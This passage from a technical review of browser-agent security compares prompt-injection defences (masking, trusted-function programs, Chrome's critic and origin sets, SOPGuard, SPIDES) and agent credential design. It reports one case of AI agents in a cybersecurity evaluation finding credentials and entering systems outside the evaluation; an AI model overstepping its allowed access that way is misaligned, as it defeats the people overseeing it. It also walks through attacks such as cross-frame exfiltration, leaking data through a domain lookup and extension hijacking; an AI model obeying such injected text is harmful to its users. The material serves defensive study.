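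COBRA blocked all 199 attack cases in the full benchmark and kept 97% of the utility of the plain planner-reader design, though that design itself fails many tasks. Zingrillo and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it broke the limits in force, so steering the agent to a poor brand of paper within those limits wouldn't count. Unless the user has approved a description of the site's operations, COBRA can restrict which sites the agent contacts but not what it does there.

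### Masking what strangers wrote

The planner can see much of a page safely if software first removes the parts that strangers wrote. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing each one with a labelled placeholder, such as `id: review:2`. On a shopping site, the agent still sees the search box, filters and buttons. It also still chooses one action at a time, so nobody has to predict what each screen will show.

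To find out about paper jams, the agent sends a question about one placeholder to a quarantined model and specifies the type of answer: yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date, or a choice from a fixed list. The question "Does this review complain about jams?" can only return yes or no, so the instruction about the gift card never reaches the agent. The agent can ask at most five questions about each element and offer at most ten choices, which makes it hard to reconstruct hidden text piece by piece.

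This guarantee depends on an honest site owner and on correct labels for every untrusted element. The first condition may fail for the invoice agent, because the supplier runs the portal and may have planted the line. On a marketplace, the owner can't vouch for sellers' product names and descriptions, so the software has to mask those too, and the agent has to choose the paper largely through typed questions.

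An attacker can still cause a false answer. One malicious review has limited effect, because the quarantined model reads each review in a separate call. Choosing between masked items is riskier. In one GitLab example, the user wants to invite a colleague to a repository called `dotfiles`, and the agent asks whether each hidden name is the right one. If the attacker's repository produces the first yes, the agent sends the invitation from that repository. Nikolić and colleagues suggest querying all the candidates and treating more than one yes as a sign of tampering. That could work for a unique name, but a request for printer paper may legitimately match several products.

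Tests of masking covered 100 tasks across ten purpose-built websites and 41 types of GitLab task, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On the purpose-built sites, the agents completed about as many tasks as they did without masking, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. On GitLab, agents gave up on four types of task that required free text, such as a contributor's name. Letting the user approve the extracted text solved this.

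The security test used strengthened versions of the attacks in WASP, a benchmark of prompt injections against web agents, and ran them on GitLab with Claude Sonnet 4. The attack success rate across test cases was 17% without a defence and zero with masking. Deliberately mislabelling the one element that contained the attacks raised it to 6%. The test is small, with only 12 attacker goals, and the design itself is better evidence for the guarantee than the zero success rate.

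Labels are harder to get right at scale. Hand-labelling took 15 to 30 rules per site. Nikolić and colleagues also had a model infer the labels from the page's structure, with the text removed so that nothing on the page could mislead it. The model found all the untrusted element types on Reddit, but the results imply that it missed about 7% on Booking.com and 10% on GitLab. Automatic labels may reduce the risk, but they can't support a strict guarantee.

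Choudhary and colleagues combine masking with a small fixed program for each action. Before the reader sees any untrusted content, the planner decides which questions to ask for the next step and how the program may use the answers. The program can copy a review into a form without showing the text to the planner. Another model locates buttons on the masked screenshot, so an advert can't get the agent to click on it. This system completed 53.55% of the WebArena tasks, nearly matching the undefended agents. The tests included no attacks, so the case for the system's security rests on its design and assumptions.

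### Replacing the screen with functions

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) object in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* to having any model locate buttons on an unmasked screen, because misleading content can divert a click even when the plan is fixed. They argue that websites, unlike many desktop programs, let a planner work without predicting what the screen will show, because it can use operations the site's servers already handle, such as searching a shop or adding an item to the basket.

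Baya, a system Chow and colleagues described in November 2026, works this way. Before the agent handles any requests, developers write a set of trusted functions for each site. One function takes a search query and returns a list of products with their names, prices, stock and ratings. If the site's servers offer no suitable operation, the developers write a function that operates the web page behind the scenes.

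A coding model with no access to the live shop then writes a program that searches for printer paper, discards anything that costs $30 or more, fetches the reviews, and adds the best-rated box without complaints to the basket. To judge the complaints, the program can call a model that has no tools. The coding model tests the program on invented data, and a separate process runs it on the real site. If the program fails, the coding model receives a restricted error message and can revise the program up to three times. The message must not contain any text from reviews or other users, because an attacker could use that text to influence the coding model.

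The planted review is therefore only data and can't add a gift card step to the program. A dishonest review could still affect which box the program chooses, and Chow and colleagues exclude such manipulation from their guarantee. They also assume that the site's operator and the functions are trustworthy.

Baya completed an average of 77.8% of 581 WebArena tasks across three models. Agents that chose one action at a time completed 66.7% with access to both the functions and a browser, and 55.1% with only a browser. Fixed plans worked far better here than in the test by Choudhary and colleagues, most likely because they relied on functions with known behavior rather than predictions of what would be on the screen. On GitLab, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main model, Baya completed 92.9% of tasks and masking completed 75.3%.

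These results depend on functions that Chow and colleagues built by hand for four sites. The results also exclude all 31 tasks that involved more than one site. Functions can make a simple job longer. Reordering an item takes one click on a shop's "Reorder" button, but through the shop's programming interface it means finding the old order, creating a basket, adding the item, supplying the delivery and billing details, and submitting the order. On the shopping site, GPT-5.6 Luna did better choosing actions one at a time with the same functions (69.0%) than with Baya (62.0%).

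In 84 WASP attack cases, Baya never took a step towards the attacker's goal. The other agents took such a step in 16.2% of cases with the functions and 25.5% without, but they completed attacks in only one of the 12 combinations of agent, model and site, at a rate of 5.6%. Baya therefore prevented many steps towards the attacker's goal, but few of them would have led to the intended harm in these tests. It averaged 327 seconds and $0.70 per task, compared with 60 seconds and $0.16 for the browser-only agent, though reusing programs for common tasks would reduce Baya's time and cost.

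### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Google Chrome's agent has to work on sites that nobody has labelled or written functions for. Its planner reads the page, which Parker acknowledges makes it inherently vulnerable to prompt injection. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each proposed action against the user's goal before Chrome carries it out. The critic receives only metadata about the action, not the unfiltered page, so text on the page can't reach it directly. If the critic rejects an action, the planner receives feedback and tries again, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user.

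*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) describes the critic as part of auto browse, Chrome's feature for delegating web tasks. Both Google articles name CaMeL as a partial inspiration, but Chrome's planner reads untrusted content, which CaMeL's planner never sees.

In the printer paper task, Chrome's planner reads the malicious review and may propose adding the gift card. The critic should reject this because a gift card is unrelated to the request. But if the review leads the planner to choose the attacker's brand at $29, the action matches the request and the critic will probably approve it. The critic's decision also depends heavily on how fully the metadata describes a click.

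Berschadski claims that the critic "vetoes the action instantly" when an attack tries to hijack the agent. Parker is more cautious and more convincing, describing the critic as one of several layers, along with limits on which sites the agent can use and confirmations from the user. The critic is a model and can misjudge an action. Neither article gives an attack success rate or a task completion rate for it.

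| Design | What has to hold | What it rules out | Tasks completed | Attack results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan with branches | The attacker can't reach the planner | Actions missing from the plan | 31 of 109 on the first attempt, 62 within five | 89.5% of steering attacks succeeded |
| Masking | The site owner is honest and every label is correct | Strangers' text reaching the planner without the user's approval | About as many as undefended on purpose-built sites | 0%, against 17% undefended |
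| Program built from trusted functions | The site's operator and the functions are trustworthy | Operations missing from the program | 77.8%, against 55.1% for a browser-only agent | No step towards the attacker's goal in 84 cases |
| User Alignment Critic | The critic judges each action correctly | Nothing with certainty | No figure given | No figure given |

### Tasks that don't fit

If the user in the shopping example instead wants the cheapest paper from any shop on the web, Chrome's agent is the best suited of these designs. Baya can't search shops that have no trusted functions, and masking loses its guarantee on shops without reliable labels. A fixed plan with branches could be used, but such plans tend to fail when the agent has to explore unfamiliar sites.

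If the user wants a summary of the paper's reviews, masking lets the agent see their free text only with the user's approval. With Baya or the fixed plan, the reader can write the summary as long as no later action depends on it. Chrome's agent can also write the summary, but its planner has to read every review.

A request to return the paper by following the seller's emailed instructions is even harder to handle, because the necessary steps are in untrusted text. Baya and the fixed plan can't support this, since their planners must finish before anyone opens the email. With masking, the user would have to approve the instructions first. Chrome's agent could attempt the task, but the critic would offer little protection. The user has asked the agent to do what the email says, so even a harmful step may appear to serve the user's goal.

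An earlier analysis cited by Chow and colleagues found no WebArena tasks of this last kind. But benchmark tasks are usually well defined, and Chow and colleagues acknowledge that real requests often aren't.

The monthly invoice task is well defined and always uses the same portal, so writing a few trusted functions for it is probably worth the effort. The builder would still have to keep the supplier's error messages away from the model that repairs the program.

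## Limiting access across websites

Suppose a user asks a browser agent to add a recipe's ingredients to their basket at an online grocery shop where they are signed in. The agent reads the recipe on one origin, keeps the ingredients in its prompt, and types them into a search box on another. The same-origin policy would stop a script on the recipe page from doing this, but it doesn't restrict the agent.

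An attacker could exploit the same freedom by posting a malicious comment below the recipe, without needing a fault in the browser's code. The comment might contain instructions to forward the user's latest email to a stranger, paste the user's delivery address from the shop into the recipe site's comment form, or add an expensive bottle of truffle oil to the basket.

Data can also cross between sites when nobody has planted malicious text. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* tested the open-source browser BrowserOS on a page that displays a second site in a frame. The agent copied the framed site's data into the outer page every time. It never copied data between the two sites when it visited them one after the other, with no malicious text on either.

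### What seven browsers allowed

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents in late January and early February 2026. They built pages on two domains, each with a harmless fact about someone called Alice. For example, the outer page stated that Alice liked cats, and a frame embedded in it from the other domain stated that she liked horses. If an agent mentioned horses when asked which animals Alice liked, it had read the frame. Because agents behave inconsistently, they repeated each failed request at least three times in a new chat.

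Similar tests were run with separate tabs and with text fields. In the last test in the table, the user told the agent to take any actions specified on the page, and the page contained an instruction to fill in two fields.

| Agent | Reads frames from another site | Reads tabs from another site | Types text for the user | Followed the page's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
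| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

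Every agent received pages as the signed-in user would see them, which could include private content. Firefox was the most restrictive. When the user clicked a button to summarise a page, Firefox put the outer page's text into a fixed prompt and left out any frames. Copilot read tabs from different sites freely but couldn't type into them.

The four permissive agents could read another site's frame and act on a page. Claude for Chrome had the broadest powers because it is an extension with access to every site and can run its own JavaScript in any page or frame. Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode also read passwords displayed as dots.

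Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated one complete data theft, against Atlas in Agent Mode. The user asked the agent to summarize a page that contained a frame from another domain. The page contained instructions to include the frame's content in the summary and enter the summary into a form, which automatically sent it to the attacker's server. The attack also let a frame steal content from the page around it.

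That second version is more worrying because adverts are often frames inside other sites' pages. The first version requires a sensitive site that lets other sites frame it and still receives the user's cookies when framed, which is now uncommon. OpenAI declined the researchers' report, saying it lacked a full prompt injection attack.

Chrome, Claude and Comet met the other conditions for the theft, but the researchers had no working injection for them and hadn't tried to develop a sophisticated one. They did use text in a frame to make Claude change the surrounding page, but only after the user had confirmed the action.

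Later tests suggest that those three refusals offer little reassurance. In June 2026, *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* introduced SOPBench, in which an agent handles private data on one site and then does an ordinary task on another that contains malicious instructions. The benchmark includes a few saved copies of real pages, but the results here come from its imitation sites. When the attacker controlled a whole Google Form, Atlas leaked the targeted data in 29 of 30 attempts, and Comet running Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked it in 28 of 30. When the attacker could only post on a GitHub page, Atlas leaked it in 12 of 30 attempts and Comet in 15 of 30.

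Chat history can also carry information from one site to another, even after the user has closed the first. Near the end of the Washington study, Comet correctly listed seven animals that Alice liked, drawing on pages and conversations from different domains. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that a phishing site could leave a false phone number for the user's bank in this history. The site would need no hidden instructions to do this, and the agent might repeat the number weeks later even if it recognised the site as fraudulent during the visit.

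### Old web attacks in a new form

Trail of Bits compares its attacks on browser agents with two familiar attacks on websites. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a site to run a malicious script as if it were the site's own. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes the visitor's browser send a request to another site, and the browser attaches the visitor's cookies.

A planted document that changes an agent's answers resembles cross-site scripting, since in both cases software treats data as instructions. Trail of Bits used a PDF and a note on GitHub to make agents claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. The text also included an instruction to give a harmless description of the document if the user asked for a summary, which would have made the trick hard to spot.

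In another test, instructions on one site made the agent open a different service where the user was signed in, read the user's name and put it in a web address. Trail of Bits likens this to cross-site request forgery, because the agent's request carried the user's cookies. The attack through the agent is more powerful, however, because the agent can read the other site's reply and pass it on. An ordinary forged request can change something on the other site, but the same-origin policy normally prevents the attacker from reading the reply.

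The firm also stole contact names and message snippets from an Instagram account by sending its owner a direct message containing instructions for the agent. The agent followed them when the user asked it to summarise the page or the latest message. The malicious text and the private data were on the same site, and the agent leaked the data through Instagram's own chat, so a rule about crossing between sites would not have prevented the leak.

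Even a web search could reveal private information. The agent searched for nearby restaurants, worked out the user's city from the personalised results, and sent the city to the attacker.

Restricting which sites an agent could contact didn't always prevent data theft. In one case, the agent put stolen data in front of `wikipedia.org` to form the name of a nonexistent site. The lookup of that name was unencrypted, so anyone monitoring it could read the data. Trail of Bits doesn't name the products it tested because their makers declined coordinated disclosure. It adds that many agentic browsers run versions of Chromium, the software Chrome is built on, that are weeks or months behind on security fixes. An attacker who steers one of those agents to a malicious page might be able to compromise the browser itself.

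### Commands from a malicious extension

A browser extension can give an agent orders without putting any text on a web page. In September 2026, Gal Weizman of Forever Security published a set of attacks called BragJack, which require the victim to first install a malicious extension. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) lists Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome as affected.

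These agents take commands from a web page or component that the browser trusts, such as the Gemini application built into Chrome. Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome, Edge* reports that researchers used a browser extension to alter that application's network requests and replace one of its scripts. Chrome then carried out the extension's commands, such as opening local files and taking screenshots, as though Gemini had sent them. Comet's agent also accepted commands from a poorly protected Perplexity test domain, which the researchers used to make the agent summarise the five latest emails in a test account and send the summary to another address.

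Weizman calls this prompt forcing. Unlike an injected instruction, the malicious prompt arrives through the channel that normally carries the user's requests, so scanning pages for suspicious text won't catch it. As in Anthropic's internal exercise, comparing the agent's actions with the user's request may not help either.

*Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (Хакер, 2026) describes a malicious extension that could take control of AI assistants in Chromium browsers using only ordinary permissions to change pages and network requests. In Edge, it exploited the moment when the agent switched between thinking and acting modes. Google and Microsoft have fixed their flaws, and Weizman knew of no real attacks. An extension with broad permissions can already read many web pages, but controlling the agent also gives it access to the user's files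 and lets it carry out tasks across several sites.

A simpler attack had appeared two months earlier. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold Security found a way for any other extension to trigger one of nine built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome. Claude's extension didn't check that a person had made the click that started a task, so six lines of code could fake it. The tasks could read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar, and they ran silently if the user had turned on the "Act without asking" setting.

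### A separate profile with few logins

The simplest remedy is to keep other accounts out of the agent's browser. Trail of Bits recommends giving the agent a separate browser instance.

A separate profile with no logins works fairly well for the recipe. The agent can read the page and fill a basket as a guest. The comment's request for the latest email fails because the profile isn't signed in to a mailbox, and the agent has no saved delivery address to reveal. The truffle oil could still end up in the basket, but the user can remove it before paying. A clean profile also protects against BragJack if the user installs no other extensions in it, because browsers keep each profile's extensions separate.

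Using a separate profile is less convenient. The guest basket exists only in the agent's profile, so the user has to check out there, without saved addresses, past orders or a loyalty discount. Signing in to the shop restores these, but it also gives the agent an address that it could paste into the recipe site's comment form. The agent still can't access the mailbox. A separate profile thus limits which accounts an attack can involve, but it doesn't control what information the agent moves between the sites it uses.

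Trail of Bits also suggests replacing general browsing tools with a separate tool for each service. A grocery tool that could only search for and add items could not read the address, but someone would have to build one for every shop.

### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Google's design for Chrome is meant to control what the agent does on each site while keeping the user's logins. Parker describes two lists of sites for each task, which Google calls Agent Origin Sets. The agent may read sites on the read-only list, and it may also click and type on those on the read-writable list. When the planner proposes a new site, a separate gating function decides whether the task needs it. That function receives no untrusted web content, so a malicious comment on a page can't influence it directly.

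In the recipe task, the recipe site should be read-only and the shop read-writable. The gating function should refuse access to the mailbox because it is irrelevant to the task. The agent couldn't paste the delivery address into the comment form, because it may not type on the recipe site. Chrome's separate check on URLs is meant to stop it from hiding the delivery address in a link. The lists would not stop the agent from adding truffle oil, since the shop is writable, but the User Alignment Critic is meant to catch that.

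Chrome also hides frames from sites that aren't on either list. This hides most adverts from the agent, but it can also hide useful content. If the recipe site loads its ingredients in a frame from another company's server, the agent won't see them unless the gating function has approved that company's origin. If the shop has no saffron, the agent needs approval to try a second shop. The gating function would stop useful work if it were too strict, and could admit a site that the attacker wants the agent to visit if it were too lenient. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that it's unclear how Chrome judges relevance or how well that judgement withstands malicious input.

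In December 2025, Parker wrote that Google had first implemented a simpler version of the design in Chrome, which tracked only the read-writable list. In that version, the recipe site has to go on the same list as the shop, so the list doesn't stop the agent from pasting the user's address into the comment form.

Google released auto browse on January 28, 2026. Berschadski's later article for Google Cloud describes restricting the agent to origins strictly relevant to the immediate task. That is true of both versions, so it doesn't show which one Chrome runs. Parker's account is still the strongest evidence of that, and it's safest to assume that the agent can type on any site it is allowed to read.

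The Washington tests found that Chrome with Gemini read frames from another domain. This may not contradict Parker, because the researchers were asking Gemini about a page they had open, and the design lets the agent use data that the user chooses to share. But users who ask for a summary can't count on the lists to hide an advert's text from the agent.

### Counting the sites a session has read

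For the longer term, Trail of Bits proposes a rule that requires no judgement about relevance. The browser keeps a list of every origin whose content has entered the conversation, and treats each attached file as a separate origin. The list then determines where the agent may send requests:

- If the list is empty, the agent may contact any site.
- If it contains one origin, the agent may contact only that origin.
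- If it contains two or more, the agent may not contact any site, because nobody can tell which one influenced its output.

Once the agent has read the recipe, it can contact only the recipe site. All three attacks fail because it can't open the mailbox, read the delivery address or add truffle oil. But it also can't open the shop, so it can't complete the user's task.

The user can get around this by copying the ingredients into a new chat. That chat starts with an empty list, so the agent can open the shop and fill the basket there. The malicious comment stays in the old chat as long as the user doesn't copy it too and the new chat doesn't inherit the old one's memory. Copying the ingredients is a reasonable amount of work for one recipe.

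Trail of Bits' rule is much less reasonable for comparisons. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) gives the example of Gemini comparing prices for a family trip across several airline and hotel sites. The rule would confine the agent to the first airline's site. It would also restrict web search, because Trail of Bits treats search results as content from many origins and would allow a search only while the list is empty. Taken literally, this means an agent could search for a recipe but not open any of the results.

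The rule is easy to enforce and doesn't depend on a model's judgement, which makes it attractive for tasks that stay on one site. Some leaks are still possible in those tasks. An agent that reads a malicious Instagram message is still allowed to contact Instagram, so it could reveal the user's other messages in a reply.

### Tracking where text came from

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* proposes a more flexible system, SOPGuard, which tracks pieces of text instead of restricting the whole session. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard labels the text with the page's origin. If the agent summarises the text or calculates something from it, the result inherits the label. Before the agent writes text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with that page's origin. If any differ, it pauses and asks the user to approve or deny the action.

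The agent's own output is the hardest text to label. If every new sentence inherited the labels of everything the agent had read, almost every action would trigger a warning. SOPGuard therefore prompts the agent's own model to identify which earlier text it used. With GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3, the average overlap between the predicted and correct sets of origins was at least 0.955, where 1 is a perfect match, even after the agent had read ten sites.

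In BrowserOS, SOPGuard reduced the rate of unauthorised transfers in the benchmark to zero. The agent completed about as many tasks as before and took 2% to 6% longer. Attacks designed to make the model mislabel its text raised the rate only slightly. Transfers that the user approves don't count as unauthorised, so the result shows that SOPGuard asked for approval at the right times, but the benchmark didn't test whether real users would answer correctly.

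In the recipe task, SOPGuard would let the agent open both sites but would require the user's approval before the agent typed "flour" into the shop's search box. It would also require approval before the agent pasted the delivery address into a comment or the email into a message on another site, and an attentive user would refuse. But the user would see the same warning for "truffle oil" as for "flour", because both came from the recipe site. If the shop displayed the oil on its front page, the agent could add it with a click, so SOPGuard would have no typed text to check.

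Zverev and colleagues tested SOPGuard on 28 linked websites they had built, assuming a worst case in which the attacker chose the model's response whenever the model had read malicious instructions. Between 53.2% and 73.2% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. These rates measure how many attacks SOPGuard fails to block once the model has been fooled, not how often a real agent would obey a malicious comment. The successful attacks were mostly leaks within one site and harmful actions that don't carry data between sites.

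### Labels for the parts of a page

Zverev and colleagues argue that the origin is the wrong unit for these rules, because data can leak within one site and many legitimate tasks span several sites. Their system, SPIDES, relies on website operators to label each part of a page. One label records whether the operator vouches for the content, and another lists which sites may receive it. The user keeps a list of trusted operators, and SPIDES treats everything from other sites as untrusted.

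As with masking, the agent sees placeholders instead of untrusted text, but it may reveal a placeholder's content if it needs to. Until it does, it can carry data between sites freely. After that, SPIDES treats the agent as potentially influenced by an attacker, so clicks on trusted sites need the user's approval, and private data may go only to sites on its list.

In the recipe task, how often the agent needs approval depends on the labels. If the recipe site isn't on the user's trusted list, the agent will probably have to reveal the ingredients to choose suitable products, and each later click in the shop will need approval. If the user does trust the site, and its operator has labelled the recipe as trusted and the comments as untrusted, the agent can read the ingredients and fill the basket without asking. The malicious comment stays hidden, so all three attacks fail.

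SPIDES blocked every attack in the worst-case test and completed 67.1% to 86.1% of 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which required moving data between sites. With three of the five models, an unprotected agent or SOPGuard completed more tasks. With the other two, SPIDES completed the most, partly because it hid passwords and sensitive documents that would have triggered the model provider's safety filters and stopped the task. SPIDES averaged 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard, and cost about twice as much to run as an unprotected agent.

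A large shop might label its pages if enough customers used agents, but a small recipe site has little reason to. Without those labels, a sensible setup for this task is a separate browser profile that is signed in only to the shop and, if the browser allows it, has read-only access to the recipe site.

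## Issuing credentials and an identity

A browser profile signed in only to the grocery shop still lets the agent do everything the user can do there, including changing the delivery address and placing orders. Code-execution agents often need much less access. The usual practice, which suits both kinds of agent, is to keep long-lived secrets such as passwords and permanent API keys outside the agent's environment and put a scoped token inside it. A scoped token is a credential limited to certain actions, resources or a period of time, and its issuer can revoke it without affecting the user's login.

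Secrets within an agent's reach are a risk even without a malicious prompt. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents found working credentials for the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, shared access information with each other, and got into systems outside the evaluation.

### One token from issue to revocation

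In the local version of Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the host computer's keychain, the operating system's store for passwords and keys, and never enter the virtual machine where Claude's code runs. The virtual machine gets a token that is valid only for the current session and has narrower permissions than the user. If code in the virtual machine contacts Anthropic's servers without this token, the proxy rejects the request.

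If the planted line in an invoice leads the code to reveal the token to an outsider, the outsider gains at most that session's permissions, and only until the token expires or someone revokes it. According to Anthropic, revoking the token doesn't revoke the user's own credentials, so the user can stay signed in. If the password had leaked instead, the user would have to change it and sign in again everywhere.

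Anthropic's description of the local version doesn't give the token's lifetime or exact permissions, so it's hard to judge how much a thief could do before the token stopped working. In the cloud version, session tokens expire within hours.

A short-lived token can still give a thief lasting access if it is stored with a refresh token, which a program uses to obtain new tokens. In an interview, Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker of the technology company KloudStax advises checking what is stored beside the token and tying each token to the machine or container that requested it. A protocol called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession does something similar. It requires the software to prove with each request that it holds a private key, so a copy of the token is useless without the key.

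When a service accepts only a permanent API key, a proxy outside the agent's environment can add the key to each outgoing request, so the agent never sees it. But a proxy that adds the key to any request becomes a confused deputy, because an attacker who steers the agent can use the key without stealing it. Thakker therefore recommends giving the proxy a list of permitted destinations and a separate identity for each agent. If all the agents share one key, the service's logs can't show which of them made a request. Storing the key in a vault on the agent's own computer doesn't help much, since it only moves the key elsewhere on the same machine.

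### What a session cookie allows

Websites rarely give browsers anything as narrow as Cowork's token. The grocery shop's session cookie usually gives the agent access to the whole account, and the user can't ask for one that lets the agent fill the basket but not change the address. At most, the shop may require the password again before a sensitive step, such as adding a payment card.

The shop also can't reliably tell whether the user or the agent clicked. If the agent clicks "Add to basket" in the user's browser, the browser sends the same cookie and request as it would for the user. Unusual timing or mouse movements might suggest software, but they don't show whether the user wanted the item.

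Parker explains that Chrome's password manager can sign the agent in to the shop, once the user confirms, without giving the model direct access to the stored password. This is useful because someone who learned the password could sign in from another computer months later or try it on other sites. But once Chrome has signed in, the agent can use the account without the password, so the malicious comment below the recipe can still get the agent to add truffle oil to the basket.

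Developers who copy this design should also stop the agent from reading the page while the browser fills in the password, since some agents can read passwords displayed as dots.

### Five ways to use the shop

The user can limit the agent's authority by choosing how it signs in, or whether it signs in at all.

| Choice | What the agent can reach | How to revoke access | What the shop's records show | What the shop must support |
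|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing while logged out | Public pages and a guest basket | There is no account access to revoke | An anonymous visitor | Shopping without an account |
| A separate account | That account and anything shared with it | Close the account or change its password | The agent's account | Second accounts, ideally with limited roles |
| Delegated access through OAuth | The data and functions the user approved | Withdraw the approval | The application and the user, if the shop logs both | OAuth and an interface for other software |
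| Login by user takeover, in a separate profile | The user's whole account at the shop | End that session | The user, in a separate session | Nothing new |
| The user's live session | Every account signed in to that browser | Disconnect the agent, or sign the user out too | The user, with both sets of clicks mixed together | Nothing new |

An agent comparing prices is safest logged out, but it has to log in to retrieve invoices from the supplier's portal. For that task, a separate account may be best. Business portals sometimes let a customer add an employee account that can view invoices but not place orders. The portal would then reject any order the planted line led the agent to attempt. A grocery shop is less likely to offer limited accounts, and an ordinary second account would lack the user's past orders and loyalty discount.

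OAuth is a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to their account at another service. The agent's application sends the user to the service's sign-in page with a list of the permissions it wants. If the user approves, the service issues the application a token with those permissions. The application never handles the password, and the user can usually withdraw the approval in the account settings.

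The permissions may still be too broad. In PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents*, Pankit Desai of the security company Sequretek explains that it's hard to define access precisely for a single task, so applications often receive more than they need. For example, a shop might offer one permission that covers both baskets and orders. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows more detailed permissions, so a shop that supported it could issue a token for a single order of up to $80.

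OAuth tokens normally work with a service's programming interface instead of its web pages. An agent with a token can therefore add flour to a shopping basket without looking at a screen, which avoids fake buttons and misleading adverts. But many shops don't provide such an interface.

With user takeover, the agent opens the sign-in page and pauses while the user enters the password and any code from a phone. The user should enter these on the shop's page, never in the agent's chat. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) includes a feature for requesting information from the user. Its specification warns against using it to request sensitive information, but an agent could misuse it to ask for a password. If the shop offers "Sign in with Google", the user should use the shop's own password instead, because the Google login may also leave the agent's profile signed in to the user's mailbox.

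Letting the agent use the user's live session is the most convenient choice, but what happened is hardest to reconstruct afterward. If the agent orders truffle oil that the user didn't choose, the shop records an order from the user's account in the user's usual browser. Chrome's agent keeps a log of each step, which may be the only evidence that the user didn't choose the oil.

Undoing everything the agent did in a live session can also be hard. If a page tricks the agent into approving another company's software, as in Hossen's test, that software can keep its access after the session ends. A user who suspects an attack should sign out and check the account's list of connected applications.

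For the recipe task, user takeover is probably the best way to sign in the agent's separate profile at most shops, because the user can end the agent's session without ending their own.

### Whose identity the agent should use

A separate account and OAuth both let a site distinguish the agent from its user. People still debate whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of its user.

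The main argument for giving an agent a separate identity is accountability. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes this argument in *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026. People commonly let agents use their personal passwords, and nobody can then tell whether the person or the agent carried out a transaction. NIST considers this particularly serious in finance and healthcare, where organisations may need to prove who approved something. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and linking them to the user or system that operates it.

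Separate identities also make it easier to shut down one agent without disrupting the others. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes a short-lived identity tied to evidence such as a signature of the agent's current code and model. Software checks both whenever the agent performs a critical operation. If someone has altered the agent's code, the check should fail, and the company can revoke that agent's access.

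Acting as an extension of the user has advantages too. It works on existing websites, and the user's permissions already exclude other people's data. An agent with its own broad permissions might fetch the company's salary list for an employee who isn't allowed to see it.

Companies also have to manage every new identity. The Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation, warns that companies may retire an agent but leave its identity and credentials active. An agent may also gain new capabilities while its permissions stay the same, so permissions that were reasonable for the old version are too generous for the new one. Desai adds that developers can create agents inside an application without involving the company's central identity system. In that case, nobody may know which identities to remove.

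Thakker's solution depends on whom the agent works for. An agent that sorts support tickets works for the business, so it should use its own identity, with permission to read the queue and change only routing and labels. An agent that changes a company's servers usually works for a particular engineer. It should have its own identity too, but each request should also carry the engineer's identity, and the agent should be able to do only what both it and the engineer are allowed to do.

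If the engineer may delete a database but the agent may not, the agent can't delete it, even when the engineer asks. If the agent may read 50 code repositories but the engineer may read only two of them, the agent can read only those two while working for that engineer. The logs record both names. *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), similarly requires systems to consider the user's identity in access decisions and record it in audit trails. Anthropic also thinks the answer may be to combine the two approaches.

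The combined approach is the most convincing for a company's internal systems, because the company can check both sets of permissions. The grocery shop can check only the user's account, so any tighter limits on the agent have to come from a browser setting, such as Chrome's lists of permitted sites, or from a proxy.

### NIST's progress

NIST started asking for advice on these problems in February 2026 with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). Its questions included how an agent could prove its authority to perform a specific action and how to link the agent's identity to a person's approval. NIST proposed starting with agents used inside companies, where both the agents and the systems they access are easier to monitor and control.

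NIST received more than 600 responses and has since widened the project to include consumer uses. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that a majority of respondents favoured adapting existing standards over replacing them. On September 15, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

In October, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own accountable identity, distinct from its user's but traceable to whoever launched it. The agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. The principles also separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides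 to try.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully satisfy all ten principles. It plans to demonstrate working systems and then publish a practice guide with example designs. The project was still being planned when *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) described a talk scheduled for November 10. For now, builders can use the principles to judge a design but have no finished NIST design to copy.

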